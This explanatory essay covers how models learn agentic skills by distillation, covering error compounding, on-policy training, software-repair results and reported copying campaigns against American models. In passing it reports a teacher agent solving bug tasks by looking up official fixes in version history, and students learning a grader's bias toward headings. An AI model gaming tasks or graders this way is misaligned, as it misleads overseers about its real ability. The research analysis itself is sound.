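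Suppose a student takes the right step 99% of the time. If mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the task, the student completes 90% of ten-step tasks (0.99¹⁰) but only 37% of hundred-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real agents can repair many of their mistakes. A student that goes wrong on 5% of steps but repairs nine mistakes in ten leaves a mistake unrepaired on only 0.5% of steps, so it completes 61% of hundred-step tasks, compared with 0.6% if it repaired none.

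Recordings of the teacher's runs are a poor way for the student to learn to fix its own mistakes, because they contain only situations that the teacher got into. If the student edits the wrong file, it may face a situation unlike any in its training set.

### How mistakes compound

Researchers in robotics studied this problem long before language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts on its own for T steps. T is squared because a longer task gives more chances for a first mistake and leaves more steps to go wrong afterwards. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is 0.1 mistakes over 10 steps and 10 mistakes over 100 steps.

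The remedy, DAgger, has the expert correct the imitator's own attempts. The imitator first trains on the expert's runs. It then performs the task itself, and the expert records what it would have done in each situation the imitator encountered. The trainer adds these corrections to the dataset, retrains the imitator on all of it, and repeats the process.

With DAgger, the imitator's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate in situations the imitator reaches by itself, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a mistyped file name, u is small, because the expert can list the folder and try again. If the imitator has deleted the only copy of a file, u may be as large as the number of steps left, and the limit again grows with the square of the task's length.

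*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method avoids the quadratic growth, even one that can question the expert. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can do much better than the worst case. If the imitator is trained with the −log p penalty of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and uses the same weights at every step, and the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, the imitator's shortfall grows at most in proportion to T. Longer runs contain more steps to learn from, which offsets the additional chances to go wrong. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall, adjusted for length, did not grow as the task got longer.

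Two of their assumptions may not hold when the expert is a language model. The first is that the imitator can match the expert exactly, which a small student may not be able to do. The second is that the expert doesn't choose at random, whereas language models choose their words partly at random. With experts of that kind, the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. A long task is therefore hard to copy when the student can't repair its mistakes, not just because it is long.

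### Training on the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher reads it and computes its own probability for each token the student chose. The penalty for a token is

log (student's probability / teacher's probability).

If the student assigned a token a probability of 60% and the teacher assigns it 6%, the penalty is log 10, or 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, the penalty is negative and training makes the token more likely. The average of this penalty over text the student generates is the reverse KL in Tang and Yang's experiment on facts and skills.

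On-policy distillation needs the teacher's scores for text that the student wrote, and a service that returns only finished answers does not supply them. A few scores can be enough. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that one score per position, for the token the student had written, worked about as well as scores for 64 candidates. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a version for agents in which the student proposes each part of a run and the teacher accepts or corrects it, but it also trains on the teacher's token scores. A trainer who can see only the teacher's text can ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts instead.

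Whether on-policy distillation works at all can depend on the choice of teacher. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight student with two teachers. The first was a copy of the student that other researchers had improved through reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap with it in mathematics. The second was DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student, which scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student did not improve. This was probably because DeepSeek had trained both of its models on the same data, so the larger one offered little that was new to the smaller. Training can stall even with a suitable pair. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes runs across several models and tasks in which the penalty stopped falling while student and teacher still differed substantially.

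Long attempts also cause difficulty because the teacher has to judge text it would never have written. Li and colleagues collected student attempts at mathematics problems that ran past 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and had the teacher finish them. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. Training also worked best when attempts were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and results levelled off or got worse at 10,000 or 15,000. Attempts this long may already have been impossible to correct. The models also had no tools, whereas an agent that runs a program gets error messages, which could help both student and teacher recover from mistakes.

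A student may not need to practise long tasks to improve at them. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, students trained only on short mathematics problems came close to their teachers on chains of several problems when student and teacher came from the same base model. A student with 7 billion weights hardly improved on the chains when its teacher was stronger but unrelated.

On short tasks, training on the student's own attempts adds only a little to ordinary imitation. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model notes from earlier attempts at two puzzle games and trained students to play as well without the notes. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, ordinary distillation raised the success rate from 9.4% to 51.6%, and on-policy distillation, which uses the student's own attempts, raised it to 53.9%. In Frozen Lake, where the player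 must avoid holes, ordinary distillation raised the rate from 6.3% to 35.2%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 38.3%. Over 128 test games, the on-policy students won three more games of Sokoban and four more of Frozen Lake. Each game lasted at most five rounds, so mistakes had little time to compound.

### Learning software repair from recorded runs

Despite compounding errors, students now learn a great deal from recordings of another agent's work in software repair, the best-studied case. The usual test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real bug reports from 12 Python projects. The agent has to find the fault and change the code so that the failing tests pass and no others break.

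A run reveals much of how the teacher works, even when its reasoning trace is hidden, because the user's computer must receive every command to carry it out. *SWE-Next* (2026), for example, built a training set of 3,700 runs from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an open teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B. They kept about 14,100 of its runs that fixed the bug and 4,000 that found the right file but failed to fix the bug. Supervised fine-tuning on these runs raised Qwen3-32B's score from 23.2% to 52.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 7.6% to 42.2%. Their comparison of models omits the teacher, but the highest score in it is Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 74.2%. If the teacher scored no higher than that, the larger student closed at least 58% of the gap between its original score and the teacher's, and the smaller one closed at least 52%.

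The table compares their larger student with one from *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and three trained on the earlier collections SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. All five have 30 to 32 billion weights and learned by fine-tuning alone.

| Training set | Recorded runs | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,300 | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 5,000 | 40.2% |
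| Tao and colleagues | 18,100 | 52.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | 107,000 | 64.3% |

From the first row to the last, scores rise by five or six points for each doubling of the data. The later students also had better base models and teachers, so the number of runs can't explain the whole increase. The quality of the runs matters too. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a better way of constructing the runs raised a student's score by up to 10.8 points with the same teacher and training procedure.

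Distillation can therefore now copy agentic coding well, at least for repairs to Python projects like those in the training data. Doing so still takes thousands of runs, each with dozens of steps.

### What students learn from a teacher's mistakes

Few successful runs are free of errors. The teacher calls a tool wrongly, reads the error message and tries again, so the student sees some repairs, but only of the teacher's mistakes. Tao and colleagues left the faulty steps in the text but did not train the student to reproduce them, so that it could learn what to do after an error without learning to make it. This raised the larger student's score from 50.4% to 52.6% and the smaller one's from 40.2% to 42.2%.

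A run can also succeed for the wrong reason. The teacher sometimes looked up the official fix in the project's version history, so the researchers removed that history before recording. When the history was available during the test, the larger student scored 57.6%, five points higher than without it. *SWE-Prime* (2026) similarly argues that a run that solves the task isn't necessarily suitable for learning.

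The smaller student learned the routine of software repair before it learned to make good decisions within it, much as students learn format and style early. At first, 39% of its failures came from not reproducing the bug, a standard opening step. That problem disappeared after one pass through the data, and running out of turns became the main cause, at 35%. By the end of training, most failures came from looking in the wrong place or writing the wrong fix.

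In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 8,000 runs from Django, a large web-development project, and it matched its teacher at fixing Django's bugs. A student trained on twice as many runs from other projects did not. The researchers suggest that the first student had stored knowledge of Django in its weights, while the teacher had to read the code each time. If so, part of what looks like skill at long tasks is factual knowledge of a narrow subject, which a manageable number of examples can cover.

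The researchers also didn't need to run tests to select the training data. The teacher made a change to the code, wrote a description of it, and tried to reproduce the change from the description. The researchers measured how many lines of the first change reappeared in the second, and found that requiring a closer match made little difference to the student's performance. A student can evidently learn a good deal from imperfect examples in software repair, as in mathematics.

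Students can also learn to operate a web browser from little data, although much of their skill may come from reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model on 400 recorded browser runs, then used reinforcement learning on 2,200 tasks. The model succeeded on 68.4% of tasks, averaged over three tests, and outperformed its 235-billion-weight teacher.

### When the tools change

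An agent works through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a student model with one harness, ZeroClaw, first on recorded runs and then by reinforcement learning. It then tested the student on assistant tasks with ZeroClaw and with two harnesses the student had never used.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
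|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw, used in training | 32.5% | 46.0% | 13.5 |
| OpenClaw, unfamiliar | 11.4% | 14.7% | 3.3 |
| Codex, unfamiliar | 12.2% | 16.8% | 4.6 |

The student's starting scores on unfamiliar harnesses were low, and its gains there were small in absolute terms. Relative to its starting score on each harness, the student improved by 42% with ZeroClaw, 29% with OpenClaw and 38% with Codex. Some of the skill carried over, but the student still failed more than four-fifths of the tasks on each unfamiliar harness.

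Other students have learned habits that are useless or harmful with different tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an experiment in planning chemical syntheses, where the student was trained on runs from a harness with extra tools. Without those tools, the student kept trying to call them until it ran out of turns, and its success rate was 12%, the same as before training. To avoid this problem, *Harness-Zero* (2026) proposes that the student work in the harness it will eventually use, while a second agent with access to the richer material reviews each step before the student takes it.

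Agents can fail with familiar tools when they have to use them in a different order. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) trained agents on tasks where tool A had to come before tool B, then reversed the order and stated the change in the documentation. Agents trained on recorded runs and agents trained by reinforcement learning both did much worse, and often acted as though the old order still applied.

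Some failures come simply from the format of the training data. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that students got worse after training on successful runs from OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning in one turn and its command in the next. The students learned to write turns of pure reasoning and stopped calling tools. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the command that followed, the same runs became useful training data. A trainer who saw only the first result might have concluded that the skill was hard to copy.

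### Choices without their reasons

Matters of judgement are harder to copy for different reasons. When a user asks whether to rent or buy a home, or what to cut from a speech, no program can mark the answer, and two good answers may have little in common.

Suppose a teacher's advice on renting or buying depends on eight yes-or-no facts about the user, such as whether they expect to move soon. There are 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations. If the facts could interact in any way, a student would need to see the teacher's advice for every combination. Real advice is more regular and usually comes with reasons, which makes it much easier to copy. But a reply may leave out considerations that the teacher took into account and dismissed, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined the advice. A student can often work out a missing step in a calculation, but it can't work out a missing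 consideration in the same way, because many different ones would lead to the same advice.

Supervised fine-tuning also gives the student no credit for a good alternative to the teacher's choice. If the teacher opens a speech with an anecdote and the student would have opened with an equally good question, training makes the question less likely. Training penalizes differences of taste in the same way as differences that matter.

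As with declining to answer, a student that simply copies its teacher's confidence can get it wrong. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives 70% confidence. Suppose the teacher gives 90% confidence on a certain kind of question and is right 90% of the time, while the student copies the 90% but is right only 60% of the time. The student's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Lower is better, and the student would score 0.24 if it gave 60% confidence instead. Learning to do that requires feedback on the student's own answers.

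### The teacher as grader

A trainer can partly make up for the missing verifier by having the teacher grade the student's work. The trainer writes a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the advice addresses the user's situation and whether it mentions the main risks. The student writes several replies to the same request, the teacher grades each one, and reinforcement learning makes the better replies more likely. This method needs only text from the teacher, and a reply can earn a high grade without resembling anything the teacher would have written.

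A grade also gives little information about how to improve. A mark from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so separate marks for each criterion are more useful than one overall mark. Peng and colleagues used a rubric in software repair to score how well an agent checked its work during a run. With this method, a student built on a newer base model reached 69.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 67.5% in their earlier work, but the change of base model means this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rubric. Software tests could at least show whether following the grader led to working repairs, whereas a trainer may have no such independent check for advice.

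A grader that adds a point to every grade does no harm if the trainer compares each grade with the average for the same request, as DeepSeek did with its rewards. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many requests. But the student inherits biases that favour some of its replies over others. Suppose a plain, sound reply deserves 7 and a weak one with headings deserves 5, but the grader adds 3 points for headings. The weak reply then gets 8, so training makes replies like it more likely. As with other matters of format, the student will probably learn to add headings before it learns to give better advice.

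This danger is realistic, because GPT-4o favoured a polished model over a more accurate one in school mathematics. A student also can't learn a distinction that its teacher's grades don't reflect, such as the difference between a wise recommendation and one that merely sounds wise.

### Hard to copy or hard to measure?

Poor measurement can make judgement look harder to copy than it is. Suppose the teacher's reply is better than the student's on 80% of requests before distillation and on 60% afterwards. A perfect judge would see the teacher's share of wins fall from 80% to 60%. A judge who picks the better reply only 70% of the time would see it fall from 62% to 54%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 80 comparisons at each stage to detect the change reliably with the perfect judge, and about 600 with the less accurate one. With the less accurate judge, a study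 with 100 comparisons at each stage could easily miss that the student had closed a large part of the gap.

A biased judge can produce the opposite error. If the same model grades the student both during training and in the final test, the score will rise even if the student has learned only to write what that model scores highly. In Jiang's *DistillGuard* run, the student closed 40% of the gap in its conversation score, but that figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from better advice and how much from a more familiar style.

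Better measurement would help with some of the three kinds of judgement more than others. Calibration is easy to measure wherever the correct answers eventually become known, so a student's poor calibration reflects a failure to learn rather than a measurement error. For writing, researchers could recruit enough skilled readers, hide which model wrote what, and measure how often the readers agree. Advice is the hardest to assess, because its results may take years to appear and depend partly on luck. The claim that students copy advice badly therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how training works, whereas researchers have measured the gains in software repair directly.

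## What do the reported copying campaigns show?

In 2026, American AI firms and later the US government accused Chinese developers of training models on the answers of Claude, GPT and other American models without permission. They said much of this copying targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, which would make sense if those skills were easy to copy. But the evidence consists largely of the accusers' own counts of requests. The US think tank SCSP's report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts.

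### The allegations

Anthropic has published the most detailed claims. In February, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June, it accused Alibaba in a letter to the US Senate, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures and also accused Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. All the counts in the table are Anthropic's.

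| Company | Month of the claim | Exchanges | What the company reportedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | June | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
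| Alibaba | September | over 151 million | Reasoning traces, agentic tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot | September | over 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | September | over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | September | over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | September | over 400,000 | Better versions of its own training data |

The rows cover different lengths of time. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took 14 days, for example, while Alibaba's 151 million ran from May to July. The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so adding them would probably count some exchanges twice.

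OpenAI has made similar accusations but gave fewer figures. In February, it told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that on 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked a core group of the users to Moonshot. The article also cites anonymous sources who later claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. None of the three companies had confirmed this claim.

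The US government went further than either firm. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of taking billions of tokens from American models. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, which the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it helped them.

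The advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, but DeepSeek can't have used GPT-5 to train the original R1.

### Denials and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. SCSP mentions a denial by Alibaba, but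 it concerned a separate allegation about chip supply.

Part of the American industry objected as well. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. The same month, OpenAI's Greg Brockman would not confirm accusations that Moonshot had used distillation to make its Kimi K3 model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accuse and Nvidia wants to sell chips to as many developers as possible.

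Some evidence is independent of the accusers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In them, Chinese researchers openly describe using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, then training smaller domestic models on the results. The practice is therefore real and widespread. But these documents concern small industrial models, so they provide little evidence of how the leading laboratories trained their best ones.

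Independent observers mainly disagree about how much the copied data contributed. Helen Toner, who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, accepts that Chinese companies distil American models. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she told senators that public information does not establish how much this helps, and that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese firms keep up. Distillation mainly supplies training data, and a developer also needs algorithms, chips and capable engineers.

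In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) takes a similar view from inside the industry. He considers data from leading models an excellent and efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but doubts that Chinese laboratories would slow down much without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing this data would set the laboratories back temporarily, and the independent ones most.

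CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from another US think tank, argues the opposite, on the grounds that skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns weren't worthwhile. This is a fair argument that the data was worth more than it cost, but it doesn't show how much more, because a cheap input can be worth buying for a small improvement.

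### From exchanges to capability

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February claim contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS, a think tank, cites his estimate and compares it with the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. If the exchanges were split equally among the three companies, each would have 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data.

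MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek for less than 1%. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they contained between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's fine-tuning set. The February figures therefore suggest that MiniMax obtained a large amount of data and that DeepSeek, although the best known of the three, obtained a modest amount.

One training example can also take many exchanges, because a software agent typically sends a new request at each step of a task. If a typical run has 40 steps and each one counts as an exchange, 13 million exchanges amount to 325,000 runs. That is about three times the 107,000 runs that Peng and colleagues used to train their open student model in software repair, and some of the 325,000 would have failed or repeated others.

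Many exchanges served other purposes. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to Zhipu and found that most were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. It claims that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of the replies. It also claims that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software. In some exchanges, Claude was asked only to grade another model's answers.

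Adding more examples brings diminishing returns even when the examples are good, as in *OpenThoughts*. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, though it gives no figures. If that is right, a large part of the 151 million exchanges may have added little, and a campaign ten times the size of another may have copied far less than ten times as much.

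To measure the gain directly, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the American data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that a full-scale comparison would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers run smaller, affordable experiments on open models, but the results may not hold for the largest models.

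### What the choice of targets proves

The companies' reported targets match the skills that student models have learned well in experiments. But the companies might target coding and reasoning for reasons other than how easy these skills are to copy. Coding agents are among the most valuable products an AI company can sell. A company would also naturally want to copy what a teacher model does best, and Anthropic describes the targeted skills as the ones that most set Claude apart.

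Cost and scarcity also affect what laboratories try to copy. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* attributes the interest in reasoning traces partly to reasoning being among the most expensive capabilities to develop. CNAS adds that public data can't replace expert material in fields such as software engineering, and that China has a less developed industry for producing such material. Encyclopedic facts are free on the web, so a laboratory that never asked Claude for them may not have needed to.

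Anthropic's methods for identifying distillation also affect which cases it reports. It treats a large volume of requests concentrated on a few valuable skills as a hallmark of distillation, so its published cases would lean towards such skills even if companies were also copying other things.

A laboratory's choice of which skills to target is weak evidence of which skills are easier to copy. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that coding is or isn't easier to copy than other skills. Suppose also that a laboratory would target coding with a probability of 95% if it is easier to copy, and 85% if it isn't, because of its commercial value. Learning that the laboratory did target coding then raises the probability that coding is easier to copy from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. These figures are invented, but the change will be similarly small whenever a laboratory is almost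 as likely to target a skill that isn't easier to copy as one that is.

The government's list of targets fits the theory less well. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek also sought help with legal work, creative and occupational writing, and coaching, while Alibaba sought customer-service dialogue and the creation of images and characters. Several of these depend on open-ended judgement, which should be hard to copy. The companies may have wanted only the style of such answers, which student models pick up quickly, or they may have tried to copy the judgement and gained little.

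A large number of exchanges could even mean that a skill is hard to copy. Long tasks with tools account for most of the exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, and training a software agent takes thousands of recorded runs. A company that wanted to copy only a teacher model's answer format would need far fewer exchanges. To judge from a company's choices which skills are easy to copy, one would need to know what it tried, how much data it used for each skill and how much each skill improved.

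Comparing the finished models leaves the same ambiguity. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Code-repair skills may be easier to extract, or Chinese developers may have concentrated their limited computing power on skills they could sell. CNAS concludes that the two explanations can't be told apart without the companies' own data.

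### What the lag can and cannot show

The lag between Chinese and American models is consistent with copying but does not show that Chinese developers depend on it. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A developer with fewer chips would also trail if it did not copy other models. It could still read published research, hire people who knew how others had trained their models, or rediscover the same methods more slowly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats replicating innovations as one way laboratories with little computing power keep up with those that have more.

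The gap doesn't closely follow the alleged copying either. Reading approximate values from Epoch AI's chart, SCSP puts the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The gap therefore narrowed fastest before most of the campaigns in the advisory, which dates DeepSeek's to late 2024 and the others to mid-2025 or after. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown more without the later campaigns. SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation.

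These figures measure the gap between countries, which is different from the lag of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Many leading Chinese models have open weights, but so do some American ones. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights and highlighted its use of distillation throughout training, according to Caixin Global. Developers can also distil from other open models instead of Claude or GPT. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects this to become more common as those models improve, and suggests that they may be easier to distil from. A skill from an American model could then reach a Chinese one through an intermediate student model, without any exchange that an American firm could count.

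Timing can sometimes narrow down what a teacher model contributed. The advisory states that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3. That left time for some late fine-tuning but not for shaping the long pretraining stage, so most of Kimi K3's ability must have come from elsewhere. Older Claude models and Moonshot's own work are both possible sources.

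Despite the lag, a distilled model may match or beat the original at some tasks. In April, a White House memorandum stated that models built through unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. When a student overtakes its teacher, its developer has probably added something beyond distillation, such as reinforcement learning with a verifier.

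A sudden loss of access would be better evidence than the lag of how much Chinese models depend on copied data. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's early estimate that new protections cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models depended heavily on that data, their progress should slow noticeably, whereas Beren would expect little change. However, the same article reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's models instead, which weakens the test.

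### Do safeguards carry over?

The lag, whatever its cause, means that abilities found only in leading American models are likely to appear elsewhere within months. Anthropic's main warning is that they will appear without safeguards. In February, it wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In September, it stated more firmly that the safeguards do not transfer. It published no refusal rates to support either statement.

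Part of the claim must be true, because some of Claude's protections are programs separate from the model. These programs, called classifiers, examine conversations and block dangerous ones, so a student trained on the model's answers can't acquire them. The student could still learn the refusals that the model itself writes, because they are text like any other answer.

When a teacher's refusals appear in the training data, a student can probably learn at least their wording. Lin and colleagues found that tuning changed few words in the models they compared, but those words included the openings of refusals. One of their comparisons involved Vicuna, a student of ChatGPT. This doesn't show that Vicuna refused the right requests, because deciding which requests are dangerous takes judgement. A student might learn to apologise convincingly but still refuse harmless questions and answer harmful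 ones.

Data collected to teach coding will contain few refusals. If one request in 10,000 drew a refusal, a set of 100,000 examples would include ten. That might be enough to teach the wording of a refusal, but hardly enough to teach the teacher's boundary between explaining a security flaw and exploiting one.

In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT, a firm that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested whether a teacher's restrictions carry over to its students when the training data never touches on them. The firm trained students on the outputs of DeepSeek, which avoids certain political subjects. On the firm's core set of paired political questions, DeepSeek showed a gap of about 45 points, far more than chance would produce. Every student stayed within one point of its base model.

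The result comes from a brief account by the firm that built the test, and it concerns political censorship. Refusals to help with weapons might transfer differently, but the same explanation should apply to both. The training data had no China-sensitive content, so the students saw no examples of the censorship. CTGT adds that, according to research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, this effect should not occur when the two models start from different weights. Claude and a Chinese student would normally start from different weights too, so training on Claude's answers about programming is unlikely to pass on its refusals this way.

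The developer of a student model has more influence over what the model refuses than the teacher does. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek was collecting examples of the restrictions it wanted. A developer who wanted a model to refuse dangerous requests could likewise collect or write examples of such refusals. But if the developer publishes the weights, other people can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

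Anthropic also reports from its own research that a model distilled from a leading one can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. It gives no measurements for this claim either. The claim is more plausible for cybersecurity, which relies heavily on programming and on reasoning through long tasks. Practical work in biology also depends on specialist facts, which a student model learns poorly from a teacher's answers, although a student that reasons well could look many of them up.

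Copying adds to this danger to the extent that it makes the developer's model more capable, or available sooner, than it would have been otherwise. A model trained entirely on its developer's own data would also lack Claude's safeguards. CNAS reports that China's security services have adopted DeepSeek's models for military modernisation and surveillance, but they might have adopted somewhat weaker models just as readily.
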